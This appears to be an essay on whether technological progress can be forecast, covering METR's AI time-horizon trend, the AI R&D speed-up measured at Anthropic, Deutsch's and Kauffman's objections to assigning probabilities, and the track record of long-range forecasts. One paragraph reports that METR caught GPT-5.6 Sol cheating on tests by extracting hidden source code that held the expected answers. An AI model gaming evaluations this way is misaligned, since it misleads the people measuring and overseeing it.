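| 2020 | 27 | 7.8 |

In 1990, after thirty years, the formula's population figure was only about 5 per cent too low, but its growth rate was much too high. According to the formula, population should have been growing by 0.99/(2026.87 − 1990), or 2.7 per cent a year. It was actually growing by less than 2 per cent, and the rate had been falling since the late 1960s. A total built up over centuries changes slowly, so it can stay close to a curve for decades after the process behind the curve has changed.

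For most of history, more people produced more food and inventions, which supported still more people. This feedback weakened when richer families chose to have fewer children. On 13 November 2026, a little over 8 billion people were alive. A cruder forecast, which assumed that the population would keep growing by about a fifth each decade as it had in the 1950s, would have done much better, giving about 9 billion for 2020.

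David Roodman, an economist then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, fitted a related model in 2020 to estimates of the world's economic output over about 12,000 years. His model includes random shocks, so it produces a range of paths, and on the middle path output becomes infinite in 2047. Since nothing physical can be infinite, Roodman took this result as a sign that the model leaves something out and must break down before that date. Such a model can still give a reason to doubt that growth will stay at its present rate for centuries, since growth has not been constant over the long run. But the model may fail decades before the date it gives for infinite output, as von Foerster's did, and its fit to past data does not show when.

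### Measuring AI by the length of a task

Forecasters of AI most often extend a trend measured by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR gives a system a set of tasks, mostly in software, and finds or estimates how long skilled people need for each. Longer tasks are generally harder for the systems too. METR fits a curve to the results, which one can write as

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where P is the system's chance of completing a task that takes a person a time t, and β sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so METR calls h the 50% time horizon. A system with a horizon of two hours completes about half of the tasks that take people two hours. It may need only minutes to do so, and it may fail at much shorter tasks of another kind. Greater reliability means a shorter horizon. With β = 1, for example, the 80% horizon is only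 a quarter of the 50% horizon.

In METR's original data, the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. When METR (2026) revised its set of tasks in January, it estimated a doubling time of 89 days for the period since 2024. A horizon of 16 hours would have to double about 3.4 times (log₂(167/16)) to reach a working month, or 167 hours. That would take 23 months at 207 days per doubling, which is close to the original rate, but 10 months at 89 days.

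The starting point is also uncertain. METR warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. It had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest. METR also found that the trend depends somewhat on the mix of tasks. But an error in the starting point has a fairly small effect on the forecast. If the true horizon were 8 hours instead of 16, one more doubling would be needed, which would delay the forecast date by three months at the faster rate or seven at the slower.

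In September 2026, more than 20 researchers, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, published a paper on the possibility of an intelligence explosion. According to the magazine Exame, some of its tentative extrapolations suggest that AI could automate research projects lasting months by mid-2028. By a rough calculation, such a date can move by more than a year depending on the assumed rate of progress. A project of three working months is about 500 hours, five doublings away from 16 hours. Counting from the spring of 2026, a system would reach a 50% horizon of that length, still failing at half of such projects, in mid-2027 at the faster rate and in early 2029 at the slower.

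Cheating by AI systems has also made them harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. The model's measured time horizon depended heavily on whether METR counted such attempts, so the same runs could support very different forecasts.

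### Test results and ordinary work

METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes longer and more open-ended tasks. Its full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially. The systems were weaker at tasks that require judgment. METR asked them to design new tests for AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. The systems also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

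Developers can train a system intensively on work that a computer can mark, such as code that passes or fails its tests. Training a system to choose good research questions is harder, because it may take years to find out whether a choice was good. The measured trend could therefore continue without applying to all of research.

The technology writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap is already very large. He compares METR's measure with figures OpenAI and Google have released about the use of AI in their own work. At 80 per cent success, horizons extrapolated from METR's results are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant gap would change the dates but not the trend. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so ordinary work would lag behind the tests by 15 months at the faster rate and by almost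 three years at the slower.

Naam thinks the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon lengthened much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations implied. If that continued, forecasts from METR's trend would become steadily less accurate for ordinary work. But in Farmer and Lafond's formula, the error from estimating the drift grows with τ²/m, which is very large when someone uses only four months of data to forecast several years ahead. The firms' staff may also give newer systems harder work, which would make progress look slower than it is. Naam's comparison is therefore good evidence that test results overstate what AI can do at work today, but weaker evidence about the future rate of progress.

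### When the rate of progress changes

All these calculations assume a steady rate. The main reason to doubt this for AI is the feedback behind Good's intelligence explosion. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, looking for signs of this feedback. They reported their findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

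Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR concluded Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The company's own index of test results showed a speed-up of 1.9 times, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8, and METR thought the true figure could be between 1.3 and 3. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. It attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to the use of AI in research, but considered that figure very uncertain. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff had estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR gave these polls very little weight, partly because a faster employee does not make the whole company faster by the same factor.

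The public cannot check most of this. Anthropic's agreement with METR allowed Anthropic to remove non-public information, and METR states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Some of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. METR pointed out that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case part of the speed-up is a return to normal.

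Some forecasters reacted strongly anyway. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, who now expects an intelligence explosion in 2027. It also quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who said some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year but agreed with sceptics that the debate urgently needs more and better evidence. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, thinks some people have moved their dates too far. He points out in *Quickly, There's No Time* that small changes in the rate of an exponential greatly change when things happen.

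The difference is even larger if the rate itself may keep rising. Suppose that some milestone is four years away at the old pace, and that the pace has just doubled. If it now stays at that level, AI will reach the milestone in two years. But if the pace doubles again each time AI makes what used to be a year's progress, the time in years is

½ + ¼ + ⅛ + 1/16 = 15/16,

or about 11 months. Continuing the series gives infinite progress within a year, which means that, as with von Foerster's formula, the assumption must fail before then. Computing power, data or the time that experiments take might stop the acceleration. Infobae reports that METR saw no sign of a major obstacle in the next 12 months, but had changed its mind several times and was not confident.

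A single measured doubling of the pace fits both cases. Six months later, the pace is still twice the old one in the first case but four times the old one in the second. A repeat of METR's assessment in mid-2027 could help to tell them apart, but only if its margin of error were narrower. A range of 1.3 to 3 around a measured doubling would become about 2.6 to 6 around a measured quadrupling, and these ranges overlap.

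## Whether unforeseen possibilities can be given probabilities

Popper argued that nobody can know a discovery in advance. Forecasters who extend trends have a good answer to this, because they can offer probabilities instead of certainties. Deutsch and Kauffman raise the harder objection that when new knowledge or new functions will shape the outcome, nobody has a basis for a probability either.

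### Prediction and prophecy

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), Deutsch reserves the word "prediction" for conclusions that follow from a good explanation, and calls claims to know what nobody can yet know "prophecy". A good explanation is hard to vary while still accounting for the facts. *Book Review*, an online summary of the book, gives the example of a proposal that eating a kilogram of grass cures a cold. Anyone could test this, but Deutsch thinks nobody should bother, because the amount could just as easily be two kilograms and nothing in the proposal explains how grass could cure a cold.

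*The Unknowable Future*, by noah, quotes Deutsch's very strong claim that no good explanation can predict "the outcome, or the probability of an outcome" when new knowledge will significantly affect events. Deutsch contrasts such cases with Russian roulette. Nobody knows whether the revolver will fire, but anyone who knows that it has six chambers and one bullet can calculate that the chance is one in six. Nobody has a comparable account of how the next discovery will come about.

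In the podcast interview *Against Bayesianism*, Walker asked Deutsch why the future of civilisation is unpredictable in principle. Deutsch described a forecaster in 1900 trying to predict energy production. Physicists had only recently discovered radioactivity, so the forecaster would have left out nuclear power. If someone had magically told him about it, he might have predicted that nuclear power would replace fossil fuels by the middle of the century and that carbon dioxide would not build up in the air. He would still have been wrong, because he could not have foreseen an environmental movement that turned people against nuclear power.

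Deutsch accepts some probabilities about the distant future. Astronomers can calculate the chance that an object from the asteroid belt will hit the Earth in the next thousand years, because they understand the orbits. He rejects the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that humanity has a one in six chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. He also thinks there is no way to estimate the chance of an impact by an object from the Oort cloud, the distant region where many comets originate. But this limit seems practical, since better telescopes could find more of these objects, and it has nothing to do with the growth of knowledge about society.

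People who share Deutsch's view sometimes cite Andrew Wiles. On the morning of 19 September 1994, Wiles was close to giving up on his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem when he suddenly saw how to complete it. Nobody was better placed to judge his chances, and he thought they were poor. But one surprise does not show that a low probability was wrong. If mathematicians give a 5 per cent chance to each of twenty proofs, they should expect about one to succeed.

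Bets present a difficulty for Deutsch. Suppose someone offers two bets at odds of 100 to 1, one that a commercial fusion power plant will be operating by 2030 and one that it will not. Hardly anybody would be indifferent between them. A person who prefers to bet against the plant thinks it less likely than not, even though its success may depend on discoveries not yet made. People can therefore have reasons to think one outcome more likely than another before the relevant discoveries. But the preference only shows that her credence is below one half, and does not prove that she has, or should have, an exact number.

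Deutsch himself makes judgements of this kind. He told Walker that he admired *Will the Soviet Union Survive Until 1984?*, a book that explained why the Soviet system could not last much longer. The Soviet Union lasted until 1991, and its leaders' new political ideas strongly affected how it ended. If the book made a legitimate prediction, a good explanation can support at least a coarse forecast of events that new knowledge affects.

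Deutsch also holds that trying to know the unknowable creates a bias towards pessimism, because people foresee problems but not the solutions that others will discover. According to Times Higher Education's *The Beginning of Infinity*, a friend of his feared in the 1970s that colour television would divide society, because its red phosphor needed the rare element europium and only some people would be able to afford a set. The friend had not foreseen liquid crystal screens. In *David Deutsch on How To Think About The Future*, an online discussion of one of Deutsch's talks, a critic asks how anybody can know which way forecasts are biased if the future is unknowable. Someone who knows that her forecasts are too pessimistic can correct them by giving some probability to "a solution that nobody has thought of".

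The deeper disagreement is about whether a probability needs an explanation behind it. In 1693 the astronomer Edmond Halley published a table of deaths by age in the city of Breslau, which people could use to estimate the chance that a man of 40 would live another ten years. The probabilities were useful because the death rate was fairly stable, even though nobody then understood infectious disease. It took a long time for medical discoveries to make the table obsolete. To estimate the probability of discoveries in the same way, a forecaster has to show that some rate of discovery is also stable.

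### Possibilities that nobody can list

Kauffman rejects probabilities for a different reason. Assigning them requires knowing the set of possible outcomes, which statisticians call the sample space. He thinks nobody can know that set for the evolution of life or the economy.

*Beyond Reductionism Twice* (2013) asks the reader to name all the uses of a screwdriver. It can turn a screw, open a tin of paint, hold a door open or, tied to a stick, spear a fish. The number of uses is indefinite, and the uses, unlike the whole numbers, have no natural order. The paper concludes that no procedure could list them all or search for a new one.

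Kauffman's main example from biology is the swim bladder, a gas-filled organ that controls how high a fish floats in the water. According to Scientific American's *The Limits of Scientific Prediction*, it evolved from the lungs of early bony fish. Those lungs supplied oxygen, but the air in them also affected buoyancy, a side effect that later became useful. Biologists can explain the change afterwards, but Kauffman thinks nobody could have listed in advance every side effect of every organ that might one day become useful. He calls the things one step away from what now exists the "adjacent possible", which swim bladders entered when fish acquired lungs. The article extends the argument to the economy, where new products give old ones new uses.

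In *Physics and Five Problems in the Philosophy of Mind* (2009), Kauffman argues that two ways of defining probability fail for the biosphere, because nobody knows the possibilities or even how many there are. The first defines a probability as a frequency, such as the share of heads in a long series of coin tosses, where the possible results are known. The second, from Laplace, lists N possibilities and gives each a probability of 1/N if there is no reason to favour any of them.

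His argument about listing has a gap, because things without a natural order can still be listed. A computer could print every possible English sentence, starting with the shortest, and would eventually print a description of every use of a screwdriver that English can express. But it could not identify which sentences describe uses that work, and some future uses may need words that nobody has coined. The obstacle is therefore recognising a new use, which may or may not be a principled limit. *Biocosmology* (2022), which develops the idea of the adjacent possible, says that writing governing laws for the growth of biological complexity is "at the very least" a pragmatic impossibility, and notes that some people think it impossible in principle.

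A forecaster can also assign a probability without a complete list of possibilities. The question "Will most new cars in 2045 run on something other than petrol, diesel or electricity?" must have a yes or no answer, and it covers every unknown fuel without naming any. But Kauffman's argument counts against giving each unknown possibility an equal probability, because there is no total number of possibilities to divide by. For a yes or no question, the forecaster has a sample space but may still have no good reason to choose 3 per cent over 30.

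vmasrani, in *A response to the EA forum (part 2/4)*, objects that the set of possible futures is infinite, which he thinks makes the expected value of the future undefined. An infinite set does not by itself prevent anyone from assigning probabilities. The number of coin tosses before the first head has no upper limit, but the probabilities ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … still add up to 1. Expected values are more fragile. If a player wins £2 for a head on the first toss, £4 if it first comes on the second, £8 on the third and so on, each possibility adds £1 to the expected winnings, and the total is infinite. So vmasrani's objection is stronger against calculations of the value of the whole future than against a probability for one event.

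### "Something I have not thought of"

Philosophers and economists who study decisions call the condition that concerns Kauffman *unawareness*. It means not having thought of a possibility at all, as distinct from thinking it unlikely. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson (2021) call it "limited awareness" and ask how anyone can reason about it.

Their first example is a conservationist who wants to remove prickly pear, an invasive cactus. She can release a moth that may eat the cactus, or she can keep paying people to dig it up. She considers two possibilities, that the moth will eat the cactus and that it won't, but not that it might eat native plants instead and become a pest itself. The example is based on events in Australia in the 1920s, when the moth did destroy the cactus, though some other introduced species turned out badly. In another example, Iceland built its first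 hydroelectric plant in 1904 instead of importing coal. The decision now looks good partly because of climate change, which the people who made it did not consider.

Steele and Stefánsson define a person as aware of a possibility if she could take it into account in her decision without further evidence or reflection. A person can therefore be unaware of a possibility because she lacks the concept or because she has forgotten it. They think people can anticipate that their awareness will grow, but not what they will become aware of. A government considering a new way to reflect sunlight and cool the planet should expect more surprises than one considering another dam, because nobody has tried the method on a global scale. Rescher similarly distinguishes predicting that people will make a discovery from predicting what it will be.

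*Unintended Consequences* (2026) describes what goes wrong without such anticipation. In its basic model, an agent learns about causes by experiment and revises her beliefs when something surprises her. She can be surprised any number of times without ever suspecting that her current beliefs also leave something out. The paper then adds an agent who knows that her beliefs may be incomplete but cannot say what is missing. If she could, she would give it a probability.

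The simplest way to represent what such a person expects is a *catch-all hypothesis*, which covers everything she has not thought of. The philosopher Chloé de Canson (2024), in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, gives the example of someone holding a wrapped book who thinks it might be a novel or poems and has never heard of short stories. Suppose his credences are

novel 0.5, poems 0.4, something else 0.1.

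When he hears about short stories, he can divide the last 0.1, perhaps giving 0.06 to stories and leaving 0.04 for anything still unknown. His other credences don't have to change, and the total remains 1.

Many philosophers think the catch-all cannot have a probability. Wesley Salmon wrote of its "utter intractability", and Richard Bradley asked on what basis anyone could choose the number when we know nothing about the possibilities it covers. Some authors therefore confine probabilities to the possibilities a person has thought of, while Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn propose giving the catch-all an indefinite credence or none. De Canson rejects the case against catch-alls. She holds that becoming aware of something means drawing finer distinctions among possibilities that one's beliefs already covered, as the man with the book does when he divides "something else".

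In 1894 the physicist Albert Michelson in effect used a catch-all when he declared that the chance of new discoveries replacing the fundamental laws of physics was "exceedingly remote". Deutsch rightly notes that Michelson had not conceived of the discoveries that soon followed, such as relativity. But Michelson could still state the possibility that some discovery would replace the laws, and his mistake was to give it far too low a probability.

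The rules of probability would not have corrected him, because they constrain how credences fit together but rarely fix their size. Piermont (2019), in *Unforeseen Evidence*, studies a patient who believes he has disease A, B or C. His doctor then tells him that C comes in two variants, C1 and C2, and that he does not have C2. The patient had no credence in C2 to revise. Piermont has him first extend his beliefs to the variants and then rule one out. If his credences were 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, and he divides the 0.3 into 0.1 for C1 and 0.2 for C2, he ends with

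A 0.625, B 0.25, C1 0.125.

A remains two and a half times as likely as B. But the theory has no rule for dividing the 0.3, and a different division would have given him a different answer.

Sometimes even the ratio between the probabilities of old possibilities may have to change. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed *reverse Bayesianism*, a rule that a person who becomes aware of a new possibility should keep the ratios between her old credences. Steele and Stefánsson reject it as a general rule. Suppose a forecaster in 1900 gave coal a probability of 0.6 and water power 0.4 as the main source of a country's electricity in 2000. If he then heard about nuclear power, he might reasonably take most of its probability from coal and so lower the ratio of coal to water power, because a country with good rivers would probably build dams anyway.

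### Counting surprises

The size of the catch-all has to come from somewhere other than logic, and the obvious source is the record of past surprises. Alan Turing devised a method for using such a record during his wartime codebreaking, and his assistant I. J. Good published it in 1953. Suppose a naturalist records 100 butterflies in a valley, and that 12 of the species in her notebook appear exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next butterfly belongs to a species she has not yet recorded is

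(kinds seen once) / (observations) = 12/100 = 12 per cent.

To see why, imagine removing one of the 100 butterflies from the notebook. It would have been new to someone who had seen the other 99 only if its species appeared once, which is true of 12 of the 100. The next butterfly should be new about as often, as long as it comes from the same population and the order of the sightings carries no information.

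A naturalist can assign a probability to the next specimen being a new species without listing the undiscovered species or knowing how many exist. *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (2024) shows how a theory of rational choice can allow for this. The paper describes past observations only by which ones matched each other, so "the next one matches none of them" is a definite event even though the new object has no name. This is a counterexample to the view that forming a probability requires a complete list of outcomes.

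The method works less well for looking far ahead. Good and George Toulmin extended it in 1956 to estimate how many new kinds will turn up in a further sample t times as large as the first. If N₁ is the number of kinds seen once, N₂ the number seen twice and so on, the estimate is

N₁t − N₂t² + N₃t³ − …

The powers of t grow only when t is greater than 1, but then they grow quickly, and small chance variations in the counts can cause large errors in the estimate. With N₁ = 12, N₂ = 8, N₃ = 5 and t = 3, the first three terms are 36, −72 and 135. The formula is therefore ordinarily used only up to about a doubling of the record (t = 1).

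Applying the method to technology also requires deciding what counts as a kind. A clerk who sorts 100 patents under very narrow headings may find 60 headings with one patent each, and estimate a 60 per cent chance that the next patent will need a new heading. A clerk who uses broad headings may find only two headings with one patent each, and estimate 2 per cent. Both can be right, because they are forecasting different events. Neither estimate measures importance, since a new type of bottle cap counts as much as the transistor. The record of transformative changes is also far too short for the method. If the agricultural and industrial revolutions are the only two cases and each is a kind of its own, the formula gives a probability of 2/2, or certainty, that the next one will be of a new kind.

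Inventions also make further inventions possible, so they do not come from a fixed population as the butterflies do. *Dynamics on expanding spaces* (2017) turns Kauffman's adjacent possible into a mathematical model with testable predictions. In the model, someone draws coloured balls from an urn and returns each with extra balls of the same colour. Whenever a colour comes up for the first time, she also adds balls of colours that have never been in the urn. Under suitable settings, the number of different colours seen after n draws grows roughly as n^γ, where γ is between 0 and 1. The chance that the next draw is a new colour then falls in proportion to n^(γ−1). With γ = 0.6, a 12 per cent chance after 100 draws would fall to about 5 per cent after 1,000.

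Even if Kauffman is right that nobody can list what comes next, the pace of novelty may follow a regular pattern. Researchers have found such patterns in the words of books and the songs people listen to. However, a word appearing for the first time in a book is usually already in the dictionary, and a song that is new to a listener already exists. This evidence is mostly about people encountering things that others already know, so it gives much less direct support to forecasts of discoveries that are new to everyone.

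### Seventy years without success

Laplace offered a rule for events that have not happened yet. If an event has occurred s times in n trials, and every possible rate of success seemed equally likely at the start, the chance that it occurs in the next trial is

(s + 1) / (n + 2).

AI became a research field in 1956. If one counts each of the 70 years to 2026 as a trial, and no existing system as a success, the chance of human-level AI in the next year is 1/72, or about 1.4 per cent. For the next m years, the rule gives

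m / (n + m + 1).

With m = 10, this is 10/81, or about 12 per cent. Counting in months instead of years makes almost no difference, because 120/961 is also about 12 per cent.

The calculation uses no fact about AI except the age of the field. Astronomers have listened for radio signals from other civilisations since 1960 without detecting any, and the same rule gives them a 13 per cent chance of detecting one in the next ten years. It gives a little over 1 per cent for a perpetual motion machine, which people have tried to build for about 800 years, even though the laws of thermodynamics rule one out. Deutsch is right that a good explanation should override the count of past failures in such a case.

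Tom Davidson, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, tried to improve on Laplace in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021). He pointed out that before the first trial, Laplace's rule puts the chance of success at one half. In 1956 it would have given even odds of human-level AI within a year and 91 per cent within ten years. Davidson replaced the one half with a first-trial probability, f. After n failures, the chance of success in the next trial becomes

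1 / (1/f + n)

and the chance over the next m trials becomes

m / (1/f + n + m − 1).

To choose f, he looked at how often people had succeeded in broadly similar projects, such as ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to develop, and famous mathematical conjectures. He favoured values between 1/1000 and 1/100 for trials of one year. Over the ten years after 2026, the formula gives these results:

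| First-trial probability | Chance in the next ten years |
|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 12% |
| 1/100 | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 2.6% |
| 1/1000 | 0.9% |

The definition of a trial can matter even more. Davidson also counted trials by research effort and by computing power, because a year in which thousands of people work on a problem offers more chances of success than a year in which twenty do. As an invented example, suppose the total amount of AI research ever done grew by 5 per cent a year for 60 years, then by 20 per cent a year for ten, and continues to grow by 20 per cent. The next ten years would then contain about five times as much research as all the years before them. With Laplace's starting assumption, counting by calendar years still gives a 12 per cent chance of success in those ten years, while counting each year of one researcher's work as a trial gives about 84 per cent.

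Davidson preferred to count each 1 per cent increase in total research as one trial, because he thought progress becomes harder as a field matures. That gives about 477 past trials and about 183 in the next ten years, for a probability of 28 per cent. The same history supports 12, 28 or 84 per cent, depending on an assumption about how research produces success. For his own question, the chance of human-level AI by 2036, Davidson's central estimate was 8 per cent, and he thought anything from 1 to 18 per cent was defensible.

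He meant these figures as a starting point that leaves out most of what people know about AI. This omission is now a serious limitation. From 2021 to 2026, AI systems went from writing short passages of code to completing software tasks that take people many hours. The formula counts those five years as five more failures, or considerably more if trials are defined by the amount of research done, and each failure lowers the estimated chance of success in the next trial. An estimate of when success will come should also take into account the progress made in those years.

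Davidson's method is good at exposing extreme opinions. Someone who gives human-level AI a one-in-a-million chance over the next ten years has to explain why it is so much harder than the other projects in every plausible reference class, and someone who gives it 99 per cent has to cite evidence beyond the age and size of the field. Between those extremes, the method's estimates mostly reflect the forecaster's assumptions.

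### What a blank possibility can do for a decision

Suppose a forecaster does establish that there is a 12 per cent chance of something transformative that nobody has thought of. Whether this helps depends on the decision. Let c be the chance of the unforeseen event, v its value if it happens, and a and b the values of two options if it does not. If the event is equally likely and equally good or bad under both options, the difference between their expected values is

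[(1 − c)a + cv] − [(1 − c)b + cv] = (1 − c)(a − b).

The unknown v cancels, and the better option is the same whatever c is. A town choosing between two library designs can therefore ignore the catch-all.

The cancellation fails if one option makes surprises more likely. With chances c₁ and c₂ for the two options, the difference includes the term (c₁ − c₂)v. Someone comparing the cactus-eating moth with digging has to judge whether v is positive or negative, and she cannot do this if the possibility is completely blank. But a little content is enough. The record of earlier introductions gives her reason to think that surprises from an introduced species are usually bad, even if she does not know which native plant the moth might eat. The agricultural and industrial revolutions are a much weaker guide to whether "something transformative" would be good or bad.

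### Evidence that could favour either side

Deutsch's claim has testable consequences, at least for possibilities somebody has thought of. One could collect old forecasts and separate the questions that depended on a new discovery from those that depended on money, engineering or elections. Forecasters are well calibrated if, for example, events they give a 10 per cent chance happen about 10 per cent of the time. If they were well calibrated on elections but not on discoveries, that would favour Deutsch. If they were well calibrated on both, he would have to explain how they gave accurate probabilities for discoveries without any basis for them.

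Calibration alone would be a weak test. Suppose that 10 out of 100 predicted discoveries happen. A forecaster who gave each one a 10 per cent chance is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell a promising project from a hopeless one. A second forecaster gave 30 per cent to 20 of them, of which 6 happened, and 5 per cent to the other 80, of which 4 happened. She is also perfectly calibrated, but she can tell which discoveries are more likely. Her Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the result (1 or 0), is therefore lower, and so better, at 0.08 against 0.09 for the first forecaster. The first forecaster's success would already count against the view that discoveries have no usable probabilities, if the rate had stayed near 10 per cent in earlier sets of questions. The second forecaster's success would show that people can judge individual discoveries in advance.

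Neither test covers possibilities that nobody had thought of, because nobody could write a question about them. To test those, forecasters could list the five most likely solutions to a problem, such as storing electricity for a winter, and give a probability to "none of these". Once enough problems had been solved, they could count how often the solution was not on the list. If that share stayed about the same from one decade to the next, a forecaster could use it as the probability of "none of these" for a new problem. If it varied with no pattern, Kauffman's scepticism would look right in practice, even if his argument from listing does not prove it.

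## What the record of long-range technology forecasts shows

If the limits on technological forecasting are practical, forecasters should become more accurate as they gather better data, train and learn from their mistakes. If Popper and Deutsch are right, forecasters' error should at some point stop falling on questions that depend on ideas nobody has had yet, whatever method they use. Both views predict improvement on other questions. A list of forecasts that failed badly therefore does little to show which view is right. Testing them requires comparing different kinds of question and different methods.

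Even a perfect forecaster would have some error on events that are partly a matter of chance. If an event has a true chance p and she announces p, her expected Brier score is

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

which is 0.21 when p is 0.3. A score above zero is therefore no sign of a principled limit. What matters is whether better methods keep lowering it.

### A hundred forecasts for the year 2000

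In *The Year 2000* (1967), Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight people with experience in science and industry rate each forecast from 1 to 5. A 1 meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, a 3 meant that the innovation might still arrive, and a 5 meant that the judge found the prediction baffling. About 45 of the 100 forecasts had an average rating of 2 or lower, which Albright counted as accurate.

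About 80 per cent of the forecasts about computers and communication passed. In every other field, fewer than half did. The best forecasts included cheap worldwide communication, perhaps by satellites, lasers and "light pipes", and the pervasive use of computers in business. The worst included human hibernation, mining with nuclear explosives, and cheap ground-based defence against ballistic missiles.

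Kahn and Wiener's forecasts were most accurate where the underlying components were getting cheaper at a steady rate, as the case for forecasting from trends would suggest. They also correctly forecast the use of light pipes before the technology worked. In 1967 light faded within tens of metres in a glass fibre, and engineers at Corning did not make a fibre clear enough for telephone calls until 1970. The forecast was coarse and concerned a use that people already wanted, and Rescher thought forecasts of that kind were possible.

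The failures had different causes. Long human hibernation needed a discovery that nobody made. Digging with nuclear explosives needed no new science, since the United States had already tested it in 1962 by blasting a huge crater in Nevada, but fallout and public opposition ended the programme. Only the first kind of failure has much to do with Popper's argument, and a total of 45 out of 100 does not distinguish the two kinds.

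At Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, asked how confident Kahn and Wiener had been. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates on their list. They also gave a second list of 25 less likely innovations, which they called even-money bets "give or take a factor of five". Odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1 correspond to probabilities between 17 and 83 per cent, so they must have put the innovations on the first list above 83 per cent. If they gave each one 90 per cent and 45 came true, their Brier score was

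0.45 × 0.1² + 0.55 × 0.9² = 0.45.

A forecaster who gave every prediction a 50 per cent chance would have scored 0.25. Kahn and Wiener denied that they were trying to predict any particular aspect of the future in the book, but Muehlhauser thinks many of its statements read most naturally as predictions.

It is harder to judge whether 45 per cent was a good result, because nobody asked other experts in 1967 how likely they considered the same 100 innovations. Kahn and Wiener showed little foresight if most experts would have given the successful ones a 95 per cent chance, but a great deal if most would have given them 10 per cent.

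### Why old forecasts are hard to mark

Muehlhauser then looked for the record of other forecasts made at least ten years ahead, and commissioned a new evaluation of some of them. He reports in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019) that he learned little from either.

Forecasts can be hard to score because they are vague. A 1964 forecast was that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, but it didn't specify how accurate a reliable forecast has to be. A 1972 forecast that the air would contain 380 parts per million of carbon dioxide by 2000 is easy to score, and it was about 10 parts per million too high. Even a precise forecast can be hard to check. A 1980 forecast was that 400 cities would have over a million people in 2000, but the available sources had no figures for exactly that year and left some doubt about what counts as a city.

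The forecasters rarely gave probabilities, so nobody can measure their calibration. They also seldom had much reason to try hard. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, the people behind even the best-known long-range studies never checked how their forecasts turned out. When some forecasters did better than others, it is unclear why, because nobody had assigned them methods at random.

A forecaster's accuracy score can depend more on the judge's strictness than on the forecaster's skill. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis credited Ray Kurzweil with 86 per cent accuracy, counting 127 of his 147 predictions as correct or nearly so. The programmer Dan Luu checked the list Diamandis had cited and arrived at 7 per cent. Both men could look up what had happened, so a gap that large must come mostly from how generously each read the predictions.

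Luu took his futurists from a list on Wikipedia to avoid choosing them himself. Of the eight he assessed, only three had made enough clear predictions with dates that had passed: Kurzweil, the physicist Michio Kaku, who scored 3 per cent, and the futurist Patrick Dixon, who scored 10 per cent. For contrast, Luu added some better forecasters he remembered, which he admits could bias the comparison. One of them, the economist Bryan Caplan, scored 100 per cent, but mostly by betting against other people's bold predictions, so a high hit rate can show caution more than foresight.

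Luu says the futurists failed because they applied one or two big ideas to everything, knew little about each subject and did not study their past errors. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that human life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and would be rising by more than a year every year within a decade. Luu points out that the figure for the United States was about 0.2 years, which Kurzweil could have found in public statistics. Errors like this one are avoidable, so they are poor evidence of a principled limit, which only the failures of good forecasters could reveal.

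Forecasters also sometimes expect too little. In *The manifold problems of technology forecasting*, the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko accepts the general impression that technology forecasts are too optimistic, but notes that computers and wireless telephones succeeded more than even some of their inventors and promoters expected. So a reader can't correct for the bias simply by adding a few years to every forecast.

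### How accuracy falls with distance

Open Philanthropy's staff avoided some of these problems by attaching probabilities and dates to predictions about the grants they recommended. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) covers 743 of these predictions that had come due and that staff had marked true or false. The average Brier score was 0.217, a little better than the 0.25 staff would have got by always saying 50 per cent.

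One can split a Brier score into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error + uncertainty − resolution.

The uncertainty depends only on how often the events happened. If a share b of them did, it is b(1 − b). Resolution measures how well the forecaster separated the events that happened from those that did not. For Open Philanthropy, the figures are approximately

0.217 = 0.004 + 0.250 − 0.037.

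The staff were well calibrated overall but not very good at telling which predictions would come true. They were overconfident when they gave an event at least a 90 per cent chance. Such events happened only slightly more than half the time, though the staff made just eight of these predictions.

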